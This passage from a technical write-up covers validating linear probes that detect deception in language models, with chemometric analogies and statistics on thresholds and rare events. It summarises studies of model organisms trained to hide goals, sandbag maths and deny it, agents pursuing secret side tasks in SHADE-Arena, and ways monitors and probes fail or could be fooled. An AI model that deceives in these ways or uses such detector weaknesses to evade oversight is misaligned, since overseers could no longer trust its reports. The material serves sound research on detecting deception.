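Suppose the gap between a probe's mean scores for deceptive and honest responses is 2 standard deviations, with 0.5 due to deception and 1.5 due to a fault in the dataset. The AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/\sqrt{2})$ by the earlier formula for normally distributed scores.

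| Test data | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out folds of the same dataset | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 0.92 |
| New data without the fault | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| New data in which the fault is reversed | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the probe ranks most honest responses above deceptive ones, even though it has picked up a real signal.

### The dispute over separate test sets

Esbensen and Geladi (2010), in *Principles of Proper Validation*, argue that the only valid test of a chemometric model uses a second dataset. They rely on the theory of sampling, which describes the errors that arise from taking a small portion of an uneven material. A scoop from the top of a grain silo, for example, may differ from a scoop from the bottom. Every future use of the model will involve new sampling errors, but cross-validation only includes those in the original dataset. Bad sampling can also cause a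 bias that changes from one occasion to the next, which no statistical correction can remove. Esbensen and Geladi conclude that chemometricians should stop validating models by resampling a single dataset, or at least disclose what this leaves out.

The argument can be written as a formula. Let a fixed probe's AUROC vary between datasets with standard deviation $\sigma_d$, and let the limited number of responses in each dataset add a chance error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If a team tests the probe on $K$ separate datasets, the standard error of its average AUROC is

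$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}{K}}$$

A larger dataset reduces $\sigma_e$, but cross-validation within it gives no information about $\sigma_d$.

The formula also shows that with only one external test set ($K=1$), the result may be peculiar to that set, and the team cannot tell how far off it is. Results for deception probes can vary widely between datasets. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type on ten deception datasets and found a mean AUROC of 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.165 between datasets. A test on one of these datasets would typically have missed the mean by about 0.165, while the mean of all ten has a standard error of about 0.05.

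Cross-validation uses every sample for testing, which is an advantage when only 50 are independent. The folds need not be random. Westad and Marini (2015), in *Validation of chemometric models*, distinguish data-driven validation from hypothesis-oriented validation. For example, leaving out one harvest year at a time tests the hypothesis that the model works in new years. This can reveal differences between years, but not a fault that all the years share. Lopez, Etxebarria-Elezgarai and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of choosing a proper validation strategy in predictive models*, warn that a model can pass reliable cross-validation and still fail to predict external samples.

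Esbensen and Geladi's conclusion holds for claims that a model will work in future, but it is too strong when cross-validation is used to choose settings. With activations, the errors that correspond to physical sampling errors come from the choice of scenarios, prompts and labelling rules. Running the same text through the same model again adds little error because the values are almost identical each time.

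Chemists themselves often neglect external validation. *The Use of Infrared Spectroscopy for the Quantification of Bioactive Compounds*, a review of methods for measuring beneficial substances in food, found that only 9% of studies used an independent test set. Another 65% used one that was not independent of the training samples, and 24% had none. Of the four near-infrared studies with independent samples, one used fruit from the following season, one fruit from a farm about 400 km away, and one commercially sourced samples. The fourth used a later harvest from the same place and season, which is only partly independent according to the review.

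Results were usually moderately worse on the independent samples than in cross-validation. In the study that used the next season's fruit, the model still explained most of the variance (0.74–0.88, down from 0.89–0.91), but its typical error roughly doubled, from 2.5–2.9 g/kg to 5.1–6.8 g/kg.

### Levels of independence

The detector's intended use should determine how independent the test data are, just as it should determine how folds are grouped. Camacho suggests that two groups of patients from one hospital may be enough to validate a model that only that hospital will use. A model for general use needs test data from a different laboratory, technician or batch. If the process being measured changes over time, the test data should be collected as long after the training data as the model will run without an update.

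The table adapts this advice to deception detectors, with examples based on the invented dataset of coding assistants and other scenarios. This is an analogy, though researchers have tested probes at each level in the table.

| What is new | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Items | More responses to the same 50 scenarios | Reliance on particular responses |
| Scenarios | 50 more scenarios by the same writers | Reliance on particular topics |
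| Kind of deception | Hiding a goal instead of misreporting test results | A signal specific to one kind of lie |
| Team | Scenarios, prompts and labels that other people made | Reliance on the first team's habits |
| Origin of the lie | A model trained to lie, with no prompt telling it to | Reliance on traces of a prompt |
| Model | A retrained version, or a different model | A signal specific to one model |

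One dataset can be new in several of these ways at once. If a probe fails on lies that another team trained into another model, the result does not show which change was responsible, so changing one thing at a time is more informative.

Testing on a different model usually requires a new probe, because that model's activations have different meanings and often a different number of dimensions. The test then evaluates the method for building probes, as nested cross-validation does, and each new probe still needs its own validation.

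### Lies that come from training

Most tests of deception probes use models that researchers have prompted to lie. Developers are more worried about a model that acquires a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it. *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the two cases.

For prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and paired each question with one prompt that encouraged honesty and one that encouraged lying. The test set had about 5,000 responses, based on 64 prompts of each type. The researchers tuned their detectors on different questions and prompts, so the test scenarios were new but similar in kind to those used for tuning.

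For trained lies, they first examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 new organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each organism had a hidden behaviour, such as fabricating citations about AI safety, doing badly on maths questions in English, or treating the user as female. It mentioned the behaviour in its written reasoning but denied it in its answer when asked.

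The researchers trained the models only on responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, so this reasoning was not conclusive evidence of what the models believed. They therefore tested some of the organisms on new tasks that involved the belief only indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is male or female. On such tasks, the gender organisms behaved as trained 60% of the time with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

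The researchers tested three detectors that did not read the reasoning:

- **The Goldowsky-Dill probe** averages its scores over the response.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe** reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when someone asks whether it has just lied. Its training examples include the same question.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.

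The table gives median results for prompted lies in the original models and for lies in the organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes still ranked the organisms' responses better than chance, so part of their fall in balanced accuracy comes from badly placed thresholds. Outdated weights cannot explain the drop, because the researchers trained new detectors for every organism.

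The researchers also prompted the original models with the instructions on which they had based the gender organisms, so that the models told the same kind of lie without fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, which suggests they failed because the kind of lie was new. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted lies, so its failure on the organisms probably came from the fine-tuning.

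The researchers also tested the detectors on prompted lies in 31 models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. More capable models were generally easier to monitor, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and balanced accuracy. This trend may not hold for trained lies, which they studied in only two closely related models.

### Why the reasoning judge had an advantage

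A fourth detector, another language model called GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read both the answer and the written reasoning and judged whether the answer was a lie.

The test's design favoured this judge. The judge read the organisms' reasoning, and the researchers had accepted those organisms because their reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A chemist would create the same bias by using an infrared instrument to select samples of watered milk and then testing how well that instrument detects water. The organisms were also not told to hide anything in their reasoning. A model that hid its belief there might fool the judge without affecting the probes.

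*Did you lie?* acknowledges this bias and describes a more general problem. Showing that a model secretly holds a belief is a form of lie detection, so a test set with verified beliefs can contain only lies that some method can already detect.

### Better results from a broader dataset

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on some of the same organisms. Its training dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each covering a different topic or format. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, extended with the truthful or false follow-up replies described earlier. Another 18% include responses that models gave in deception games, under pressure to lie, or after playing a disreputable assistant. The classes are balanced, and the researchers controlled for length and message count.

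The researchers tested four types of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the last user and assistant messages. To score a response, the researchers usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", answer it first with "Yes" and then with "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels anything that shifts both equally.

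One external test used SHADE-Arena, a set of environments where AI agents carry out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. In 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at recognising actions that served the secret task. The best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning scored 0.977. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

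The score of 0.987 is strong evidence of generalisation, since the training data was mostly short conversations. The lead over the text monitor is less certain, because it was only 0.01 on SHADE-Arena, and the choice of added question could change a probe's AUROC there by up to 0.06 even on the larger Qwen models. The researchers used different questions for SHADE-Arena and for a second environment, where less specific questions caused false alarms.

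A second test used the seven types of organism from *Did you lie?* in their newer Qwen versions, plus one new organism. The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, so some of its denials were lies and others were honest. They ran the axial probe on the transcripts without the written reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.904–0.997 on five organisms, 0.83 and 0.81 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths.

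The new organism favours a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, when the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer. It denies this when asked. For business customers, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. For free-tier users, with whom the model behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free-tier users. If so, a test run under conditions where the model behaves normally could miss a hidden goal completely.

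### The maths organism

The researchers offer a similar explanation for the AUROC of 0.63. They argue that when someone asks the maths organism about its underperformance out of context, it does not necessarily believe that it underperforms. Their evidence includes answers from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript contained an example of the organism underperforming.

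This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The example contains visible evidence that the denial is false, and FIBS trained the probe to recognise this sort of contradiction. The example may have raised the score by activating the organism's knowledge of its goal or by making the probe's task easier. The researchers had also kept only lies that a monitor flagged after reading the organism's reasoning, which suggests that this knowledge was active when the organism answered. But it might no longer have been active once the researchers removed the reasoning.

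Using a detector's failure as evidence that the labels are wrong is also risky. If researchers explain every low score by revising their account of what the model believed, the detector can never fail a test. They could avoid this by deciding which organisms hold their beliefs, and in which contexts, before they run the probe.

### Comparing the two studies

The median AUROC on the organisms was 0.75 for the probes in *Did you lie?* and 0.908 for the axial probe in *Telling FIBS*. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

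| | *Did you lie?* | *Telling FIBS* |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Simple facts, or questions about which country a city is in | 28 families of transcripts |
| Activations | One layer | Six layers and many tokens for the axial probe |
| Score | Average over the response, or the model's own answer to a question | Difference between supplied "Yes" and "No" answers |
| Organisms | 13, from two Qwen versions | 8, all from the newer version |
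| Filtering | Researchers looked for signs of the belief in the reasoning | A monitor that read the reasoning also had to agree with the label |
| Main measure | Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |

Comparing one study's balanced accuracy with the other's AUROC would exaggerate the improvement. Using AUROC for both still leaves a gap of about 0.16.

Filtering may explain some of it. *Telling FIBS* kept a lie only if the monitor flagged it, and kept an honest denial only if the monitor did not. In *Did you lie?*, the judge disagreed with an average of 18% of the labels in each class. Similar filtering would have removed those cases, some of which may have had wrong labels. By the earlier formula for label errors, an error rate of 19% would reduce an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.75:

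$$0.908\times(1-2\times0.19)+0.19\approx0.75$$

If nearly all the judge's disagreements were label errors, filtering alone could account for the gap. That assumption is extreme, since the judge must have made some mistakes too, but filtering could still explain much of the gap.

The size of the training set is probably not the main reason for the gap. *Telling FIBS* includes a self-report baseline that uses no probe and no training data. It prompts the model to say whether it responded truthfully, then compares the probabilities of a reply admitting a lie and a reply denying one. This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. On these organisms, a large training set and a complex probe gave no clear advantage over reading the model's own answer probabilities.

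The probes did beat self-report in SHADE-Arena. They also reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on politically censored answers for all but the smallest model. That test used only answers that a judge considered clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which again makes the task easier than monitoring every answer.

The most useful next experiment would run both studies' probes on the same organisms, with and without the extra filtering. For now, *Telling FIBS* is good evidence that activations can reveal some trained lies and that the near-chance accuracies in *Did you lie?* are not a general limit, but it does not establish that a broad dataset caused the better results.

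### A contest with hidden test sets

Esbensen and Geladi might have approved of the design of a July 2026 contest. According to *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the web page of the organisers, Cadenza Labs and NDIF, nine independent teams would produce the datasets. The organisers would run each competitor's detector on held-out test sets and rank it by average AUROC. Competitors never saw the final test data, so they could not use it to choose settings.

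They did have a public leaderboard, which used two other datasets, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reports that two researchers and their coding agents built about 290 detector variants and tested them on 27 datasets. Teams could submit a detector every 30 minutes, and EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. Its best entry with access to activations finished with a mean AUROC of 0.945 on the leaderboard, behind another team's score of about 0.97. These are validation scores, because EleutherAI published its account before the organisers had announced results on the private test sets.

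Luck would explain little of EleutherAI's score. The leaderboard had six combinations of model and dataset, each with 400 responses. If half the responses in each combination are lies and the AUROC is near 0.9, the standard error of the mean AUROC is about 0.007. Choosing the best of 290 equally good detectors would then raise the score by about 0.02 on average. The best baseline had a mean AUROC of 0.758, so most of the improvement over it was real on these data. But the team had spent weeks adapting its method to the kinds of lies in Iris and Notus, and this calculation does not measure how well the method would work on other kinds.

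The same detector could score very differently depending on the dataset and the model. A baseline judge that read only the text had an average AUROC of 0.961 on Iris and 0.556 on Notus. On Iris, one baseline probe scored 0.950 with Qwen but 0.475 with Nvidia's Nemotron. A team that ran only one external test could have concluded that either detector was excellent or useless, depending on the test.

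EleutherAI also ran five finished linear probes on a more varied collection of 28 datasets. Every probe worked very well on some datasets and was significantly reversed on at least one, giving honest responses higher deception scores than lies. With 28 tests at the 5% level, a probe with no signal would have about an even chance of at least one such reversal. Five independent probes with no signal would all have at least one about 3% of the time. The layer-36 probe of von Klinski and colleagues had reversed in the same way.

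A reversal is worse than a loss of signal because a reversed detector gives its lowest scores to the responses that most need attention. Flipping the sign would help only if the team knew about the reversal, which requires labelled examples from the new setting.

EleutherAI's score of 0.945 is weak evidence for probes because its method relied mostly on text and on the model's assessment of its own answers. The method used a linear probe only when a transcript included tool use and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

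External data also need checks for confounds. EleutherAI built a set of 120 conversations in which a model always replied that it did not know the answer, although in half of them it could have answered correctly. Three judges that read only the text still had AUROCs of 0.66–0.76, apparently because different models can usually answer the same questions. A probe could exploit this too, so every external dataset needs its own baselines that don't use activations.

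### One general probe or several

These reversals raise the question of whether one probe can detect all kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. The layer's share on Gemma may be small partly because the researchers tried only three layers.

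They then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The second row is only partly an external result, because the validation data came from three of the ten test datasets. The third row uses the test scores to choose a probe for each dataset, so some of the improvement is selection bias, and Natarajan and colleagues describe the result as an upper limit. They also report that specialised probes often beat the original on synthetic data where they knew the kind of deception in advance.

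The largest gain was on questions from the MASK benchmark, where models lie under pressure. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374, at which the probe tended to score honest answers above lies, to 0.697. It makes sense that instructions matching the data would help, but the improved probe would still miss many lies at any tolerable false-positive rate.

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contained enough information to separate the classes, but some of that information may have been specific to each dataset and unrelated to deception.

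Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a probe that works across datasets. They trained probes on role-playing deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets: reports that concealed insider trading, answers to direct questions about the trading, and examples of deliberate underperformance. Probes that used the whole activation had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606, respectively.

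They then restricted the probe to a few of the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data. They used labelled examples from the target dataset to choose the components, but trained the probe only on the role-playing data. With 8–15 components on average, this raised the AUROC to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance. The role-playing data therefore contained directions that worked on the other datasets, but an ordinary probe gave too much weight to other directions.

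Finding those directions without labelled target data is much harder. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe gave no improvement over using the whole activation. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe what each component represented and rate how general it seemed. The 19 highest-rated components gave an AUROC of 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on underperformance. These results all come from one model, one training dataset and one layer, and earlier work had picked that layer for its performance across datasets.

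The useful components also differed between targets. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each complete target dataset, it selected 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five appeared in more than one selection. This fits the view of Natarajan and colleagues that deception is not a single signal. *Telling FIBS* provides evidence against that view, since probes trained on one varied dataset worked on sabotage, political falsehoods and most hidden goals.

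If a developer is concerned about a specific threat, such as agents that hide failed tests, a specialised probe is a sensible starting point. Otherwise, a probe trained on varied data is safer, because nobody can choose the right specialised probe in advance. Running many specialised probes together increases false positives. If 16 independent probes each have a 1% false-positive rate, together they will flag about 15% of honest responses.

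### An external test for the invented dataset

Before any external test, the team should freeze every part of its detector, including the scaling, the layer and any question it adds to the transcript. For the first test, a second group could write 50 new scenarios about misreported work without seeing the original prompts. The model and the kind of deception would stay the same, so a large drop in AUROC would suggest that the detector depends on particulars of the first team's writing, prompts or labels.

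The next tests should match the intended use. If the detector will monitor coding agents, records of agents with a hidden side task are more relevant than trivia questions. If the developer is worried about lies that come from training, the tests should also include model organisms, along with evidence of what those models believe that does not depend on the detector. Testing on a retrained version of the original model would show whether the detector still works after an update.

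The team should report the AUROC for each dataset separately, because an average can hide a reversal on one of them. It should also report how baselines that don't use activations and the model's self-report score on the same data. If performance varies as much as it did for Natarajan and colleagues, the average AUROC across five external datasets would have a standard error of about 0.07. If the team changes the detector because of one of these results, that dataset has become part of model building, and the team needs fresh data to test the new version.

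## Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

A detector can rank deceptive responses above honest ones almost perfectly and still flag the wrong responses if its threshold is badly placed. The July 2026 lie-detection contest provides an example. EleutherAI published the AUROC and balanced accuracy of the contest's baseline detectors, and the table gives the results for Qwen models on the Iris dataset.

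| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.950 | 0.635 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.989 | 0.818 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.854 | 0.500 |
| Judge that read only the text | 0.964 | 0.828 |
| EleutherAI's final entry, with access to activations | 0.992 | 0.965 |

A detector that gives every response the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The Did-You-Lie probe ranked a random lie above a random honest response 85% of the time, but its yes-or-no decisions were useless. The contest ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC, so in the final week a badly placed threshold no longer lowered a team's rank.

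Adding the same constant $c$ to every score would produce this pattern. If $s(h_{+}) > s(h_{-})$, then $s(h_{+})+c > s(h_{-})+c$, so the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold has not moved, so some responses cross it. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 2.33 apart. The AUROC is then 0.95, and the best threshold for balanced accuracy is halfway between the means.

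| Shift in all scores | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Down by 1 | 56% | 1.5% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Down by 1.77 | 27% | 0.2% | 0.635 | 0.95 |
| Down by 3 | 3% | 0.002% | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Up by 1.77 | 99.8% | 73% | 0.635 | 0.95 |

A shift of 1.77 standard deviations reproduces the mean probe's two figures. The Did-You-Lie probe would need a shift of about 3.5 or more. EleutherAI's account does not include the baselines' thresholds, so a shift is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

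The table also shows that balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish missed lies from false alarms. A probe that misses 73% of lies can have the same balanced accuracy as one that flags 73% of honest responses, though the two would affect a developer very differently. Any report of a detector's decisions should therefore give recall and the false-positive rate separately.

### When deception is rare

Test sets usually contain about as many deceptive responses as honest ones. In ordinary use deception may be very rare, and most flags can then be wrong even if the detector works exactly as well as it did in testing. If a share $\pi$ of responses is deceptive, $R$ is the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

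$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

If a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 10,000 responses, one of which is deceptive, it flags on average 0.9 deceptive responses and about 100 honest ones. About 0.9% of its flags are therefore correct. The next table keeps recall at 90% and varies the false-positive rate and the proportion of responses that are deceptive.

| False-positive rate | Half of responses deceptive | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
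|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 47% |

Raising recall to 100% would hardly help in the rarest case, because the share of correct flags would only rise from 0.89% to 0.99%. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more. Whether 0.89% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged responses to find one deceptive one, which may be worthwhile if the deception could do serious damage, but it would make no sense to shut a model down automatically on such evidence.

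The best threshold therefore depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. If a missed deception costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, the average cost per response is

$$\pi(1-R)\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-\pi)F\,C_{\text{false}}$$

Camacho shows how much the weight given to each type of error matters, using simulated test sets of 1,000 cases, 1% of them positive. A reasonably good classifier made 112–135 errors per test set, while always answering "negative" would make about ten, which is better if all errors count equally. When Camacho weighted each missed positive as heavily as 100 false alarms, the classifier did better than always answering "negative", and lowering its threshold improved it further.

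Rare positives also make AUROC hard to measure. Camacho applied one simulated classifier to ten test sets of the same size. With 30% positives, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86, but with 1% it ranged from 0.77 to 0.89. The true AUROC does not depend on how common positives are. The estimates at 1% varied more because each test set had only about ten positives. A team can avoid this problem by including extra deceptive responses in its test set, then use the formula above with a realistic $\pi$ to predict how many flags will be correct.

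### How many responses a threshold needs

A low false-positive rate takes many honest responses to demonstrate. If the true rate is $F$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent honest responses is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $F$ gives approximately

$$F \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No false alarms in 300 responses supports a rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, while none in 100 supports only a rate below 3%. To support a rate below 0.01%, a team would need 30,000 responses without a false alarm.

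The 100 honest responses in the invented dataset come from 50 scenarios, so in the worst case they count as only 50 independent samples. Even if the detector flags none of them, we can conclude only that its false positive rate is below about 6%.

Spectroscopists have made a similar calculation for accuracy. In *Sample size planning for classification models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013) found that 5–25 independent samples per class can be enough to train an acceptable classifier but are too few to test how good it is. They concluded that testing a good but imperfect classifier usually takes 75–100 samples, and that showing one classifier to be better than another often takes hundreds.

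This advice works better for estimating recall than for estimating a very low false-positive rate. With 75 independent deceptive responses and a recall of 90%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. But if the true false-positive rate is 1%, a team testing 75 honest responses would see no false alarms about half the time.

The responses used to set a threshold cannot also provide a fair test of it. Suppose a team sets the threshold at the second-highest of 100 independent honest scores. Only one response scores higher, so the false-positive rate appears to be 1%. But a new honest response is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the original 100, and the top two places are above the threshold. Across repeated samples of 100, the true rate therefore averages 2/101, or about 2%, and in one sample in twenty it is above 4.7%.

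Picking the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on the test responses has a similar effect. With 100 independent responses per class, a score unrelated to deception would reach about 54% balanced accuracy on average. *Telling FIBS* set its thresholds on test data, so its recall at a 2% false-positive rate may be slightly too high. A team should use separate responses to train the probe, set the threshold and test the result.

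The responses used to set the threshold must also resemble those the detector will monitor. Alpman and Altun set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, then applied them to the safe half of XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words and harmful questions with similar wording. Difference-of-means probes raised false alarms on 31% of the safe questions when transferred from another model, and on 27% even when trained on the same model.

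They then set the threshold on a random half of XSTest's 250 safe questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times. The false alarm rate averaged close to 5%. As Alpman and Altun point out, any score, even a random one, would give this result, because the held-out questions come from the same source and are equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Evidence that a probe works therefore has to come from its recall at that threshold. Transferred difference-of-means probes caught 81.1% of the harmful questions, and transferred logistic regression caught 50.7%.

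### When the instrument changes

A calibration model built on one spectrometer often gives biased results on another, because the second may read slightly too high at every wavelength or shift a peak by a few nanometres. Measuring all the training samples again would be expensive. Chemists instead measure a small set of transfer samples on both instruments and use them to convert new spectra into what the first would have recorded, so the model and its threshold can stay the same.

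Let $X_{\text{old}}$ and $X_{\text{new}}$ contain the transfer spectra from the two instruments, with one row per sample and the columns centred. Direct standardisation looks for a matrix $F$ that turns one table into the other:

$$X_{\text{old}} \approx X_{\text{new}}F, \qquad F = X_{\text{new}}^{+}X_{\text{old}}$$

The symbol $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution, or the smallest one if there are many. A new spectrum $x$, written as a row, becomes $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}+(x-\bar{x}_{\text{new}})F$.

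For spectra with 601 readings, like those of the olives, $F$ has 361,201 entries, and a few dozen transfer samples cannot determine them. Piecewise direct standardisation reduces the number by predicting each reading on the old instrument from a few neighbouring readings on the new one:

$$x^{\text{old}}_j \approx a_j+\sum_{i=j-k}^{j+k} f_{ij}\,x^{\text{new}}_i$$

With $k=2$, each regression has only five weights and a constant. This suits the way spectrometers differ. For example, if the new instrument records everything one column too far to the right, the weight on the right-hand neighbour is 1 and the other weights are 0.

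### When the language model changes

Like a replacement spectrometer, a fine-tuned or updated language model gives different values for the same input. If the change is simple enough to write as $h' = Ah+d$, where $A$ is a matrix and $d$ a vector, the old probe's score becomes

$$s(h') = w^{\top}Ah+w^{\top}d+b$$

If $A$ is the identity matrix, every score moves by the same amount, $w^{\top}d$, so the ranking stays the same and only the threshold needs correcting. If $A$ rotates or stretches the activations, the ranking can change too, and the probe needs new weights.

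Some real changes do seem to be simple. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrote probe directions as weighted sums of as few as ten activations, which makes the probes insensitive to any change of the form $Ah+d$. They report that simple transformations of the activation space are sometimes part of the reason a base model's probe works poorly on a fine-tuned version. Because these transformations account for only part of the failure, and only in some cases, the finding does not show that a simple correction will usually be enough.

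A probe's ranking of prompts can survive considerable changes to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful prompts, then ran them unchanged on two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17–35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ leaves a share $\cos\theta$ of the gap between the classes along the old direction. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, this share would be 82–86%, and the measured share was 88–98%.

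Because a uniform shift in scores does not change AUROC, these results do not show whether the old thresholds still worked. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both AUROC and accuracy at the original threshold on models whose refusal of harmful requests had weakened after fine-tuning. The original probes kept AUROCs of 0.750–0.995, but their accuracy at that threshold was 0.60 or less in 49 of 72 cases. Accuracy was lower when the scores had shifted further. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts gave accuracies of 0.45–0.97, so it repaired some probes but left others useless.

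A team can reset a threshold using only harmless prompts, because the false-positive rate depends only on them. If all scores have shifted by the same amount, the reset also restores recall. But if the scores of harmful prompts have shifted differently, recall may have dropped sharply even though the false-positive rate is correct, and the team will not know unless it tests some harmful prompts.

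When the direction has changed too, a team can adapt the idea of transfer samples by running the same texts, which need no labels, through both models. Piecewise standardisation has no equivalent for activations, because neighbouring entries have no special relation to each other. Direct standardisation has one, but $F$ would have 67 million weights for activations with 8,192 entries.

Alpman and Altun made the problem manageable by requiring $F$ to be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. When the two models have activations of the same width, the solution is

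$$F = UV^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } X_{\text{new}}^{\top}X_{\text{old}} = USV^{\top}$$

is a singular value decomposition. The old probe's weights $w$ become $Fw$ in the new model, so the conversion adds nothing to the cost of running the probe. The researchers fitted such rotations on 600 unlabelled sentences and moved probes between six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of difference-of-means probes on their main tasks.

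| Task | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness data (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Safe and unsafe questions (XSTest) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Difficulty of maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Less restricted maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks, reproduced the activations of ordinary sentences more accurately but transferred probes less well, even with 20,000 sentences. Alpman and Altun found that these maps shrink the directions in which ordinary sentences vary little, and that part of a probe's direction lies along them. For the maths probe, about 40% of the weights' squared length was outside the quarter of directions with the highest variance. Chemists normally judge a standardisation by how well it reproduces the old spectra. The equivalent test here would have favoured the maps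 that transferred probes less well.

The labels in all four tasks depend only on the text. In a test of sycophancy, the label instead depended on whether the new model changed its answer to agree with the user, and the difference-of-means AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The models often changed their answers in different cases, so a probe that correctly predicted one model's behaviour could be wrong about another's. Deception detectors have the same problem, because an updated model may lie where the old one was honest. Transfer samples can align the activations of the two models, but a team still needs labelled responses from the new model to measure the detector's recall. If the team has kept the original training texts and their labels still apply, retraining the probe takes little compute and, as Alpman and Altun say, is usually preferable.

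### Recognising unfamiliar samples

A linear probe gives a score to any activation, however strange. It also ignores every change at right angles to $w$, so an activation unlike anything in the training data can get a perfectly ordinary score. Chemometricians guard against this with two distances. They fit a principal component analysis to the training data and keep $k$ components with directions $p_a$ and variances $v_a$. For a new sample $h$ with component scores $t_a = p_a^{\top}(h-\bar{h})$, they compute

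$$T^2 = \sum_{a=1}^{k}\frac{t_a^2}{v_a}, \qquad Q = \left\lVert h-\bar{h}-\sum_{a=1}^{k}t_a p_a\right\rVert^2$$

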